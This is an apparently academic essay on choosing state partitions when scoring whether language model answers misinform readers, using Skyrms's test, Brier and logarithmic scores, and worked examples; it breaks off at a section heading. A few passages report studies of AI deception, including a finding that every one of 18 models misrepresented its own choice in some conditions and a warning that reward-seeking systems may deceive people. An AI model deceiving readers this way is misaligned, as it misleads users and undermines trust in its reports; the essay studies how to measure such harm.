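# Choosing world-state partitions for judging open-ended language model answers

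## Signals, states of the world and what counts as misinformation

Philosophers and biologists who study signals judge a message by how it changes the receiver's probabilities. Roughly, a message is misinformation if it moves those probabilities away from the truth. Applying this idea requires a list of possible states of the world to which the receiver assigns probabilities. Theorists devised the measure for games that include such a list in their definition. A language model's answer in ordinary prose doesn't come with one, so anyone who wants to measure the answer this way has to supply it.

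Suppose a reader asks a language model about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model answers that the bridge opened in 1937, joins San Francisco to Marin County, and still has the longest main span of any suspension bridge. The first two statements are true, but the third stopped being true in 1964. The reader knew none of this beforehand and now believes all of it. Did the answer misinform her?

Someone who grades the answer as a whole will mark it wrong, while someone who grades each statement separately will find two correct and one incorrect. The answer is good enough for a reader who only wanted to drive to Marin County, but not for one compiling a table of record spans. These graders and readers agree about the bridge and about what the answer says, but they disagree about which differences between possible worlds should count.

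### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced sender-receiver games in 1969. Skyrms (2008) describes the basic version in *Signals*, a draft of the book he published in 2010. Nature picks a state at random. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. What each player gets depends on both the act and the state. In an everyday example from *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019), a husband phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet, and brings an umbrella if she says it is.

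A state is one of the ways the world might be that the measure distinguishes. If the measure lists only "rain" and "no rain", drizzle and downpour are the same state. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez represents the states as a random variable, a fixed set of possibilities whose probabilities add up to one. A receiver's credence in a state is the probability she gives it. Her prior is her credence before the message, and her posterior is her credence after it.

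Signals in these games inform the receiver through how often senders use them in each state, because they have no built-in meaning. Suppose three states are equally likely, and a sender always uses the same signal in states 1 and 2 and never uses it in state 3. A receiver who knows this and gets the signal updates the probabilities of the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

### Skyrms's test and the three cups

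In his 2010 book, Skyrms defines a message as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. We call this Skyrms's test. He counts misinformation as deception when senders send it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense.

Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, work through one of Skyrms's own games, which uses the signal just described. When state 2 is the true state, the signal leads the receiver to choose a safe act that gives her 8 in either remaining state, although the best act for state 2 would have given her 10. The sender gets 10, but would have got only 2 if the receiver had been fully informed. The signal also raises the probability of state 1, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is misinformation by Skyrms's test. Because the sender gains and the receiver loses,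 Skyrms also counts it as deception. He used a modified version of the game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible.

Fallis and Lewis think that nobody in Skyrms's game has been misled, and they use a shell game to argue this. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third and find nothing. Your credences move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), exactly the shift in Skyrms's game. The probability of one false state has risen, but you have only learned one place where the ball is not. The problem arises whenever a message merely rules out a false state, because the remaining states take over its probability in proportion to their own, and any false state among them becomes more probable along with the true one.

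The test can also classify two successive messages as misinformation even though a single message with the same combined effect would not be. Suppose state 1 is true and a first message moves the receiver's beliefs from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation because the probability of false state 2 rises. A second message then moves her beliefs to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is also misinformation because the probability of false state 3 rises from 1/5 to 1/4. Together, however, the messages raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

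An earlier paper, *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), framed the objection as Skyrms's signals leaving the receiver less well informed than she could have been. This objection concerns withheld information and does not show that the signal made her worse off than silence would have.

### The accuracy test

Fallis and Lewis keep the thought that misinformation takes the receiver further from the truth and change the way of measuring the distance. On their accuracy test, a message is misinformation if it makes the receiver's credences as a whole less accurate. That calls for a score. Lewis and Fallis (2016), in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, set out the two that matter most here. Both measure inaccuracy, so lower is better. Write *b* for the credence in the true state:

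- Logarithmic score: −ln *b*
- Brier score: (1 − *b*)², plus the square of the credence in each false state

A ball is under the first of three cups. When you turn over the third cup and find it empty, your logarithmic score falls from −ln(1/3), or 1.10, to −ln(1/2), or 0.69. Your Brier score falls from (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 to (1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 1/2. Because both scores fall, seeing the empty cup did not misinform you.

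Both scores are also strictly proper, meaning that a person expects her own credences to be less inaccurate than any others. A score without this property would reward her for reporting credences she does not hold.

The logarithmic score depends only on the credence in the true state. Under this score, the accuracy test reduces to the first half of Skyrms's test, so a message misinforms exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining credence is spread over the false states, and is worse when that credence is concentrated on one of them. With only two states, any probability the true state loses goes to the false one, so Skyrms's test and both versions of the accuracy test must agree.

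With three states, evidence can raise someone's credence in the truth and still make their credences less accurate overall. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, imagine a physicist in 1887 who gives credence 0.04 to the truth, that light needs no ether to travel through, and 0.48 to each of two ether theories. The Michelson-Morley experiment rules out one of these theories. Her credence in the truth nearly doubles, but her credence in the other ether theory, which is also false, rises to 0.92, and her Brier score gets worse. The table compares this case with the empty cup and with a signal from Martínez that lowers the probability of the true state while ruling out a false one.

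| Case | Shift in credences | True state | Skyrms's test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) | first | misinformation | 1.10 to 0.69: better | 0.67 to 0.50: better |
| Martínez's signal | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0) | second | misinformation | 1.10 to 1.20: worse | 0.67 to 0.98: worse |
| Ether experiment | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) to (0.08, 0.92, 0) | first | misinformation | 3.22 to 2.53: better | 1.38 to 1.69: worse |

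Lewis and colleagues take the ether case as evidence against the Brier score, since ruling out a false theory looks like clear progress. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* argues in reply that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, and that a good score should give weight to this. The point has some force for model answers, because a reader who thinks the bridge opened in 1938 is better off than one who thinks it opened in 1837, and neither the plain Brier score nor the plain logarithmic score reflects the difference. Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the two scores, which is reasonable for their purposes, but anyone who scores actual answers has to choose one and state which they used.

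Either choice has drawbacks. The accuracy test does not count as misinformation some signals that most people would call deceptive, including the settled mimicry by which one firefly lures another and eats it. Martínez observes that neither Skyrms's test nor the accuracy test accounts for payoffs, although a receiver may well care more about an error that lowers her payoff.

### The sender's benefit

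Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that misinformation is deceptive only if the sender benefits from it, because the benefit explains why the misleading signal is not an accident. They drop his further condition that the receiver must be worse off, since people tell white lies for the listener's own good.

It is hard to say what counts as a benefit. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 by misleading the receiver and would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so by Skyrms's reckoning she benefits. But she could have got 12 by sending a signal that conveyed nothing, so misleading the receiver looks like a mistake. This section is about the misinformation half, which depends on the list of states, and the dispute over benefit doesn't affect that list.

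### From the game to a language model and its reader

Much of the game also applies to a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, prefer. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a reward model captures people's evaluations and supplies the training signal. The language model is the sender, its output is the message and the person reading it is the receiver. The receiver's act is whatever she does because of the output, such as giving it a high rating or running the code. Kenton and colleagues suggest treating higher reward or lower loss as the sender's benefit, which developers can measure far more easily than biologists can measure fitness. They also warn that a system with an incentive to be convincing may deceive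 people, since a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth.

The sender-receiver game is an imperfect model of a language model answering a reader. The sender in the game sees the true state, while a language model may have no idea what it is. This difference matters little for misinformation, which depends only on the true state and the reader's credences before and after the answer. The reader's posterior is harder to determine. Game theorists usually let the receiver respond as if she knew how the sender chooses signals, so her posterior can be calculated. A human reader doesn't know this about a language model, so an evaluator must either ask her what she now believes or make an assumption about it.

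The largest gap is in how the state of the world is specified. Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from animal signalling, which is met when a person registers something, Y, from the system (Y can be a silence), responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is false. The definition is functional because it doesn't refer to intentions. It works well for an alarm call, where X and not-X are the only states needed, but the answer about the bridge has no single X.

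The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives a more formal definition. A signaler emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief "about the underlying state" and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the act actually or potentially benefits the signaler, the act is a rational response to the belief, and the belief conflicts with the signaler's own. This definition also lacks a procedure for identifying the possible underlying states.

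That last condition also differs from Skyrms in comparing the receiver's belief with the signaler's belief rather than with the facts. If a model has absorbed a wrong date from its training data and passes it on to a reader who believes it, the two agree, so the condition fails even though the reader has been misinformed. If the model's output instead departs from its own mistaken view and happens to be right, the condition holds even though the reader has a true belief. For deception that builds up over many steps, the survey does use the facts, requiring the receiver's beliefs to diverge persistently from "the ground truth". *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) also uses the sender's belief as the standard. In its economic model, the state is a single number, and the cost of deceiving grows with the squared gap between the receiver's expectation of that number and the sender's.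 Skyrms's test and the accuracy test both use the true state.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) treats functional definitions like these as a behavioural baseline, useful for classifying risks but too blunt to explain why a model selected the behaviour. Even this baseline requires a set of states, which experimenters often get by building a game. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models choose option A or option B and write a message to the other player about the choice. The messages were open-ended, but the only states were A and B, so the researchers could check each message against the choice. Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions.

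### Partitions, and the main ways to choose one

A partition is a list of states, called cells, of which exactly one is true. "The bridge opened in 1937" and "the bridge opened in some other year" form a partition. "The bridge opened in 1937" and "the bridge joins San Francisco to Marin County" do not, because both are true.

One partition is finer than another if it splits the other's cells, and coarser if it merges them. The credence in a merged cell is the sum of the credences in its parts. An example from Skyrms shows how the right degree of detail can depend on the receiver. One sender observes whether *p* is true and another observes whether *q* is true. Each has a two-cell partition, and combining their reports gives a finer partition with four cells. A receiver with a different best act for each combination needs all four. Another receiver may need to know only whether exactly one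 of *p* and *q* is true, so two cells are enough for her. Her partition is coarser than the four-cell one, but it is neither finer nor coarser than either sender's.

The three statements about the bridge can be true or false in eight combinations, so the partition has eight cells. Grading the answer as a whole keeps the cell where all three are true separate and merges the other seven into one, and such merging can reverse a verdict.

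An evaluator can also examine either the text or its effect on the reader. Skyrms and Barrett distinguish a signal's content from the information it carries. For example, when a street vendor calls a fake watch a "genuine Rolex", the statement is literally false, but a wary buyer learns from it only that the vendor has made the usual opening claim. An evaluator judges content by checking statements against the facts, and effect by asking readers what they now believe.

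The simplest choice is the whole-answer partition, which has two cells: the answer is correct, or it is not. Claim-by-claim scoring gives each statement in the answer its own true-or-false partition and adds up the scores. A fact list is a set of true-or-false questions that the evaluator fixes before seeing the answer, so it can include facts the answer doesn't mention. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) similarly represents the state as a row of facts about which a speaker may lie, tell the truth or keep silent. A task-success partition has cells that depend on whether the output does the job, for example whether a program passes every hidden test (a check that neither the model nor the reader has seen).

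## How regrouping the states changes the verdict

An evaluator who merges cells can change the verdict on a message without changing what the reader believes. Under Skyrms's test, splitting cells can change the verdict from a pass to misinformation but never the reverse. Under the accuracy test, splitting or merging can change it in either direction.

### Skyrms's test gets stricter as the partition gets finer

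A message passes Skyrms's test if and only if no false cell gains probability. The half of the test that concerns the true cell is redundant, because if the true cell loses probability, the false cells together gain what it lost, so at least one of them must gain.

A message that counts as misinformation under one partition still counts as misinformation under any finer partition. Under the original partition, the message raised the probability of at least one false cell. If that cell is split, the smaller cells are all false too, and their probabilities add up to the original cell's. Since the total rose, the probability of at least one smaller cell must have risen.

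The converse fails because your credence in a small false cell can rise even when your credence in the larger cell containing it does not. In the shell game, when the ball is under the first of three cups and you see that the third is empty, your credence in the second cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but your credence in "the second or the third" falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Seeing the empty cup is therefore misinformation if each cup is its own cell, but it passes if the second and third cups share a cell.

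Anyone with an interest in the result can therefore change it easily by choosing the cells. With a single cell that covers everything, no message is ever misinformation. Finer cells can make even a correct answer fail. Suppose a reader spreads her credence evenly over the ten years from 1930 to 1939, and a model tells her, correctly, that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. If the cells are years, her credence in every false cell drops to zero and the answer passes. If the cells are months, the true one is May 1937, but her credence in each month of that year rises from 1/120 to 1/12. She is now ten times as confident that the bridge opened in January 1937, which is false, so the answer fails. An answer that gave the month would fail in the same way if the cells were days.

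Any message that changes the reader's credences and leaves some question open is misinformation under some partition. If the true cell did not gain probability, some false cell did, so the message already counts as misinformation. If the true cell did gain, it can be split by a question on which the message has no bearing, such as whether a coin tossed in another city landed heads. If the coin landed heads and the reader has no idea how it landed, the cell "1937, and tails" is false, but its probability has risen by the same proportion as that of "1937, and heads".

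Philosophers have complained about milder versions of this. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that the test counts useful but ambiguous signals as misinformation, even when the sender has too few signals to give each state its own and is doing the best it can. Prose answers are always in that position, because no answer of readable length can distinguish every way the world might be. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, give the example of monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste bad. A predator that sees a monarch and learns to leave it alone loses nothing, yet the sight raises the probability that a viceroy is present, when none is.

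Skyrms relies on his other conditions, that the sender benefits and the receiver loses, to keep such signals from counting as deception. He also suggests that the receiver's loss is not an important condition. Birch points out that without that condition, deception would include all useful but ambiguous information that regularly benefits the sender. For a model trained on human ratings, where the benefit is a good rating, that would cover most helpful answers.

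### The accuracy test can flip in either direction

Suppose a reader wants to know when the bridge opened. One partition has three cells, which are 1937 (*t*, the true cell), any other year in the 1930s (*u*), and any other decade (*F*). A coarser partition merges *t* with *u*, so it only separates the 1930s from other decades. The table shows two messages under both partitions.

| Message | Partition | Shift in credences | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
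|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *t*, *u*, *F* | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 2.30 to 1.61: better | 1.22 to 1.04: better |
| First | *t* or *u*, *F* | (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) | 0.51 to 0.92: worse | 0.32 to 0.72: worse |
| Second | *t*, *u*, *F* | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 1.20 to 2.30: worse | 0.74 to 1.34: worse |
| Second | *t* or *u*, *F* | (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2) | 0.51 to 0.22: better | 0.32 to 0.08: better |

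After the first message, the reader is twice as confident of the right year but less confident of the right decade. The second message makes her more confident of the right decade, the 1930s, but less confident of the right year, 1937, because it shifts her towards other years in that decade. These reversals come from asking about the year in one case and the decade in the other. They don't depend on the choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores, which agree in every row.

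Under the logarithmic score, merging *t* with *u* reverses the verdict when *u* moves in the opposite direction to *t* and by a larger amount. This is because the score depends only on the credence in the true cell, which is *t* before the merger and *t* plus *u* after it. In the first message, *t* gains 0.1 while *u* loses 0.3.

Merging two false states leaves the logarithmic score unchanged, but it can reverse whether a shift in credence improves or worsens the Brier score. The physicist of 1887 got a worse Brier score when the Michelson-Morley experiment ruled out one of her two ether theories. If the two are merged into "some ether theory", her credence in that falsehood drops from 0.96 to 0.92, and her score improves from 1.84 to 1.69. Merging can also turn an improvement into a worsening. Suppose the first of three states is true and credences shift from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.45, 0.275,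 0.275). This lowers the credence in the truth but splits the rest evenly between the two false states, and the Brier score improves from 0.50 to 0.45. With the false states merged, it worsens from 0.50 to about 0.61. An evaluator who expects arguments about how finely to divide the wrong answers therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

Even finding a cup empty, the standard example of a harmless observation, does harm under one grouping of the states. Fallis and Lewis ask how eliminating a false state could take anyone further from the truth, and this grouping shows one way. Suppose the only question is whether the ball is under the second cup, and the correct answer is no. Your credence in that answer was 2/3 before you turned over the third cup and is 1/2 now. On that question you are worse off by either score, and you would get worse odds if you bet on it.

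### The firefly that copies a mating signal

Firefly mimicry has the same structure, and here philosophers disagree about the verdict. A male *Photinus* firefly flashes, and a female of his species flashes back. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, have evolved to copy the reply and eat the male when he arrives.

Suppose there are three possible states, in which a mate is nearby, a predator is nearby, or nobody is nearby. Before any reply, the male's probabilities for these states are (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). Mates and predators reply equally often, no reply comes when nobody is nearby, and evolution has adjusted his responses to those facts. After a reply, his probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0). In the table, the reply came from a predator.

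| Partition | True cell | Its probability | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mate, predator, nobody | predator | 0.05 to 0.50 | 3.00 to 0.69: better | 1.72 to 0.50: better |
| mate, no mate | no mate | 0.95 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.69: worse | 0.005 to 0.50: worse |
| predator, no predator | predator | 0.05 to 0.50 | 3.00 to 0.69: better | 1.81 to 0.50: better |
| somebody, nobody | somebody | 0.10 to 1.00 | 2.30 to 0: better | 1.62 to 0: better |

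In 2017 Fallis and Lewis used the three states and accepted the result. They wrote that once the mimicry has settled, the flash only rules out the false state in which nobody is there, so the predator's signal neither misleads nor deceives, though they allowed that it was sneaky. They also thought the signal had been misleading when the mimicry was new, because it then made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. That earlier verdict also depends on the partition. A male who took every flash for a mate would move to (1, 0, 0). He would be badly wrong about mates and predators, but his probability that somebody was there would still have risen, correctly, from 0.10 to 1.

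They considered two ways to avoid their conclusion and adopted neither. The first was to give up the idea that a misleading signal makes the receiver less accurate, but then they would have to say that the empty cup misled you. The second was to count keeping somebody from learning more as deception, although most philosophers call that keeping a person in the dark rather than deception.

Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about the firefly. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they call mimicry a prototypical case of animal deception and offer a new account of what a signal means, under which the flash does mislead the receiver. As Artiga and Paternotte describe it, the difficulty for any such account is to keep the flash from meaning "either a sexual partner or a predator", which would be true whoever sent it. Several theorists avoid this by taking the meaning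 from situations in which the signal is not deceptive. Skyrms and Barrett, for instance, use the part of the game where sender and receiver want the same thing. The flash then means "mate", which is false when a predator sends it.

Someone who fixes the signal's meaning as "mate" in effect chooses the second row of the table. The 2017 arithmetic is still correct for the other three rows. One could favor the second row because the male is looking for a mate and the predator exploits his belief that he has found one. But that reason comes from what the male wants and how the signal evolved, and can't be derived from his probabilities.

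### Joint states or separate propositions

When an answer bears on several facts, an evaluator can score the reader's credences over joint states, each of which settles all the facts, or she can score the credence in each fact separately and add up the results. The second procedure uses several two-cell partitions, each coarser than the joint one. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, the philosopher Jeffrey Dunn constructs a case where the two procedures give sharply different verdicts. He states it with three abstract propositions, *A*, *B* and *C*, but it is easier to follow as a story.

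A traveller asks about a hotel that has new owners (*A*), an open pool (*B*) and breakfast included (*C*). She thinks the owners probably haven't changed, in which case she expects a pool and breakfast, but she thinks new owners would almost certainly have dropped both. A model tells her that the hotel has new owners, and she updates her beliefs as probability theory requires.

| Joint state | Before | After learning *A* |
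|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* and *C* all true (the actual state) | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| *A* and *C* true, *B* false | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| *A* and *B* true, *C* false | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| only *A* true | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| *B* and *C* true, *A* false | 0.80 | 0 |

The other three joint states have no credence at any point, and the columns fall slightly short of 1 because of rounding. Her credence in the actual state has gone up about fivefold, so the logarithmic score over joint states improves, from 5.81 to 4.14. Her credence in *A* has risen from 0.2 to 1. But her credences in *B* and in *C* have each fallen from 0.806 to 0.03. The Brier scores, counting one squared error for each proposition, add up as follows:

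- Before: 0.8² + 0.194² + 0.194² ≈ 0.72
- After: 0² + 0.97² + 0.97² ≈ 1.88

She has corrected her mistake about the owners but is now wrong about the pool and the breakfast, which she had right before. Dunn calls this a bad trade and uses it to argue against the principle that ruling out a false state is always progress. The joint logarithmic score still improves, because it depends only on the probability of the actual state, which has risen.

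The joint score has some merit, though. By the rules of probability, her credence in the actual state is the product of her credence in *A*, her credence in *B* given *A*, and her credence in *C* given both. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so her starting score of 5.81 breaks down into 1.61 for doubting *A*, 3.50 for thinking that new owners would have closed the pool, and 0.69 for being undecided about breakfast if they had kept it. Learning *A* removes only the 1.61. The joint score therefore includes a penalty for the mistaken conditional belief before she has any occasion to use it, whereas the summed score counts the mistake only when she draws the conclusion.

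A true message that misleads only because of what its reader already believed looks blameless under the first procedure and harmful under the second. For judging how an answer affects readers who act on their beliefs about pools and breakfasts, I think the second procedure correctly counts as harmful only what the reader would now get wrong.

Even with the Brier score, scoring joint states and summing over propositions can give opposite verdicts. They agree in the original hotel case, where both scores get worse and the joint score goes from 1.67 to 1.87. Dunn then supposes that the pool really has closed, so that the second row of the table is the actual state. Its credences are the same as those of the first row, so the joint score worsens by the same amount. But the traveller is now right about the owners and the pool and wrong only about breakfast, and her summed Brier score improves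 from 1.33 to 0.94. Dunn reports an improvement on the summed logarithmic score too, but the margin is so small that his rounded credences give a slight loss, from 3.47 to 3.55.

Scoring every proposition that the joint states can express, with equal weight, ranks answers the same way as scoring the joint states themselves. Eight joint states give 256 propositions, including "the pool is open or breakfast is included" and "the hotel has both or neither". The squared errors on all of them add up to 64 times the joint Brier score. This is because the error on a proposition is the sum of the errors on the states that make it true. Each state belongs to half of the propositions and each pair of states to a quarter of them. Since the errors on all the states add up to zero, the total reduces to a multiple of the summed squared errors on single states.

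She therefore has to favour some propositions over others. Dunn proposes weights that reflect the interests of the believer or the scorer, and he shows how much the verdict depends on them. For example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to an evening with both rain and wind, which is what will happen, and 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. She then rules out "neither" and rescales the rest. Her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, but her credence in "both or neither", which is also true, falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Her forecast has improved for people who want to know about rain and about wind, but it has got worse for people who want to know whether one will come without the other.

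### Verdicts that survive every regrouping

Some messages get the same verdict however the evaluator groups the states, and a definition from economics helps to identify them. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and gives two readings of "further from the truth". On the weaker reading, the beliefs after the deceptive message are a mixture of the beliefs after the alternative and beliefs that give the true state zero probability. On the stronger reading, the beliefs after the alternative are a mixture of the beliefs after the deceptive message and certainty in the true state.

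Sobel compares messages with each other. He rejects the receiver's prior as a general baseline, partly because a sender judged against it might have no way to avoid deceiving. Under his approach, a partial answer counts as deceptive whenever a full one was possible, even if it left the receiver better informed than before. He also shows that the prior can serve as the baseline if silence is one of the available messages and is assumed to leave beliefs unchanged. With silence as the alternative, his definitions apply to the shifts in this section.

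The verdict under the weaker reading depends on the partition. The second message about the bridge moved the reader's credences from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). This message satisfies the weaker reading because her new credences are one third of the old ones plus two thirds of (0, 0.9, 0.1). Yet it improved her beliefs about the decade.

Regrouping the states does not change the verdict under the stronger reading. In the first case, the message helps, so the posterior is a mixture of the prior and certainty in the true state. If certainty has weight *w*, every false state keeps a share 1 − *w* of its prior credence. So does any cell made up only of false states, and the cell containing the true state gains what the others lose. For example, if three states each start at 1/3 and *w* is 1/4, the true state rises to 1/2 and each false state falls to 1/4. Under every partition, each credence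 moves towards the truth or stays where it was.

Joyce argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that any acceptable score must reward such a shift, a requirement he calls truth-directedness. The logarithmic and Brier scores both meet it, so the message can't count as misinformation under either score, however the states are grouped. The same is true of scores summed over separate propositions, whatever their weights, because the receiver's credence hasn't fallen in any true proposition or risen in any false one. If the shift is reversed, so that the prior lies between the posterior and the truth, the message makes the receiver's beliefs worse under every partition in which their credences change.

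Sobel observes that exact mixtures are rare once there are more than two states. Fortunately, a verdict can survive every regrouping without one. It is enough that all the false states move in the same direction:

- If no false state gains probability, no merged false cell can gain either, and the message passes under every partition.
- If no false state loses probability, no merged false cell can lose, and the message never counts as an improvement.
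- If one false state gains and another loses, the verdict depends on the partition. Set the one that gained against everything else, and the message is misinformation. Set the one that lost against everything else, and it is an improvement.

The first condition is Skyrms's test, applied to the finest partition in use. A message that passes it also passes the accuracy test under every coarser partition, with any truth-directed score. The third condition covers the empty cup, the firefly and the traveller, so the verdict on each can change with the partition.

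Sobel proves that if a message moves the receiver's beliefs to an exact mixture of her old beliefs and certainty in the truth, and she responds optimally, she does at least as well in the true state as she would have without the message, whatever her payoffs. Passing under every partition does not guarantee this. Consider a shift from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.29, 0.21), with the first state true. Both false states lose probability, so the message passes under every partition. Suppose the receiver must choose between two acts, and the second act's payoff is 1 lower than the first's in the true state, 10 higher in the second state and 10 lower in the third. Before the message, she expects the second act's payoff to be 1.3 lower, so she would choose the first. Afterwards, she expects it to be 0.3 higher, so she switches and ends up 1 worse off.

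These results assume a finest partition and cover only ways of merging its cells. If cells could be split further, the verdict on any message that changes the reader's credence in the true cell could change. If the true cell is split by the result of a coin toss in another city, credence in its false half rises or falls with credence in the true half, while credence in some other false cell moves the opposite way, which meets the third condition. For example, if the bridge opened in 1937 and the coin landed heads, even a flat lie that it opened in 1936 lowers the reader's credence in "1937, and tails", which is false. Nobody would judge an answer by that cell, but only a decision about which distinctions belong on the list excludes it. Sobel finds the same dependence in plain lying. If an examination is marked from 0 to 50, a claim to have scored 51 is a lie in his model only if 51 is one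 of the listed states.

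## Setting up the states before any answer is scored

An evaluator who chooses the states after reading an answer can often choose the verdict too, so she should list the states first. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, calls the difficulty of choosing states in a principled way the partition problem. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. Someone modelling the calls could treat the two animals as separate states or as the single state "large cat nearby", and game theorists usually leave the choice to the modeller's tacit skill. Birch offers no solution, but someone evaluating a language model has the reader's request and can often ask the reader what it was for, which people who study monkeys can't do.

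The work goes in this order:

1. Write down what the reader is trying to find out or decide.
2. List the states that matter to it.
3. Add cells for the ways in which none of those states might be true.
4. Name the person, record or test that will determine the true cell.
5. Obtain the reader's credences before she reads the answer and again afterwards.

Most requests take more work to set up than a question such as when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. For that question, the states are years, historical records determine the true one, and a short questionnaire supplies the credences.

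### Questions as partitions

Sometimes the wording of a question supplies the list of states. Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers (Cross and Roelofsen 2026, *Questions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This set need not be a partition, because more than one answer in it may be true. If you ask who is coming to dinner, for example, "Paul is coming" and "Nina is coming" may both be true.

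In 1984 Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof avoided this overlap by counting only complete answers. If Paul and Nina are the only possible guests, there are four complete answers: both are coming, only Paul is, only Nina is, or nobody is. Exactly one of these must be true, so they form a partition. Ten possible guests would give 1,024 cells, but the list is still straightforward to write. "Which year did the bridge open?" is even easier to partition, with one cell for each year.

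Even a simple question can have two partitions. Cross and Roelofsen point out that "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" may be a request for a yes or no, or for the country. Suppose Jones lives in Spain and a model replies, "Yes, in Italy." A reader who believes the reply will pick the right cell if the cells are "one of the three" and "somewhere else", but the wrong one if each country has its own cell.

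Other requests give no usable list. Suppose a driver asks a model why her car won't start. The battery may be flat because she left the lights on, and she may have left them on because the warning buzzer is broken. Both explanations can be true, and a complete answer would have to include every cause, however remote. "How should I get to Marin County?" has no complete answer until the traveller says whether she cares about cost, speed or the view. "Write me a program that sorts my photographs" is an instruction, and a program is neither true nor false. An evaluator could rephrase the request as "Which programs would sort my photographs?", but each cell would then be a possible set of working programs, and nobody could list all those sets.

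### Grouping states by what the reader would do

When a question's wording doesn't give a list of states, we can get one from the decision the reader faces. In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, van Rooy assumes that people ask for information that would help them resolve a decision, and uses that decision to work out what their question means. Someone who asks where she can buy petrol may want to know every petrol station if she is drawing a map, but only one if her tank is nearly empty.

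An evaluator can put two states in the same cell whenever the same acts would be best in both. Each state has exactly one set of best acts, so the cells never overlap. Suppose the driver can jump-start the car, add fuel or call a garage. Calling a garage is the best act if the starter motor has failed, the fuel pump is broken or the ignition is faulty, so these states share a cell. If the starter motor has failed and the model answers that the fuel pump is broken, the answer passes, because the driver calls a garage either way.

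This grouping can discard too much information, because an uncertain reader also considers how much she could lose. Suppose the driver is now choosing only between a jump-start and the garage, and she reads an answer that makes a fuel leak seem more likely.

| Cause | Value of a jump-start compared with the garage | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 10 better | 0.50 | 0.50 |
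| Failed starter motor | 1 worse | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Leaking fuel line | 100 worse | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Before reading the answer, she expects a jump-start to be better than calling the garage by 5 − 0.49 − 1 = 3.51. Afterwards she expects it to be worse by 5.4, because a spark near leaking fuel could start a fire, so she calls the garage. If the battery was flat, the answer has left her 10 worse off. But grouping states by the best act leaves only two cells, "flat battery" and "something else", and her credence in each is still 0.5, so neither Skyrms's test nor the accuracy test detects any change.

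In a footnote, Birch suggests a stricter rule, treating two states as one only if they yield the same payoffs in all circumstances. He adds that real payoffs depend on very fine details of the environment, so this rule would merge few states. A weaker rule is enough for predicting what a reader will choose, which is to merge two states if the difference in payoff between any two acts is the same in both. The reader's expected gain from choosing one act over another is the sum, over all states, of her credence in each state times the payoff difference in that state. If the difference is constant within a cell, only her total credence in the cell matters. A flat battery in the rain and a flat battery in sunshine can therefore share a cell if the rain makes every option worse by the same amount.

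Under either rule, the starter motor and the fuel leak get separate cells. Skyrms's test then counts the answer as misinformation, because the false fuel leak has become more probable. The logarithmic score still doesn't change. The Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.42 because the driver's remaining credence is less concentrated on one false cause. Choosing cells by payoffs doesn't put the payoffs into the score, but Martínez builds them into his measure by rescaling each payoff so that the best outcome counts as zero distortion and the worst as one.

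All of these rules require the evaluator to know which decision the answer will inform. A curious reader may have no decision to make, and an answer that thousands of people will read serves many different decisions. If the question has its own cells, they are the better starting point in those cases.

### When none of the listed states is true

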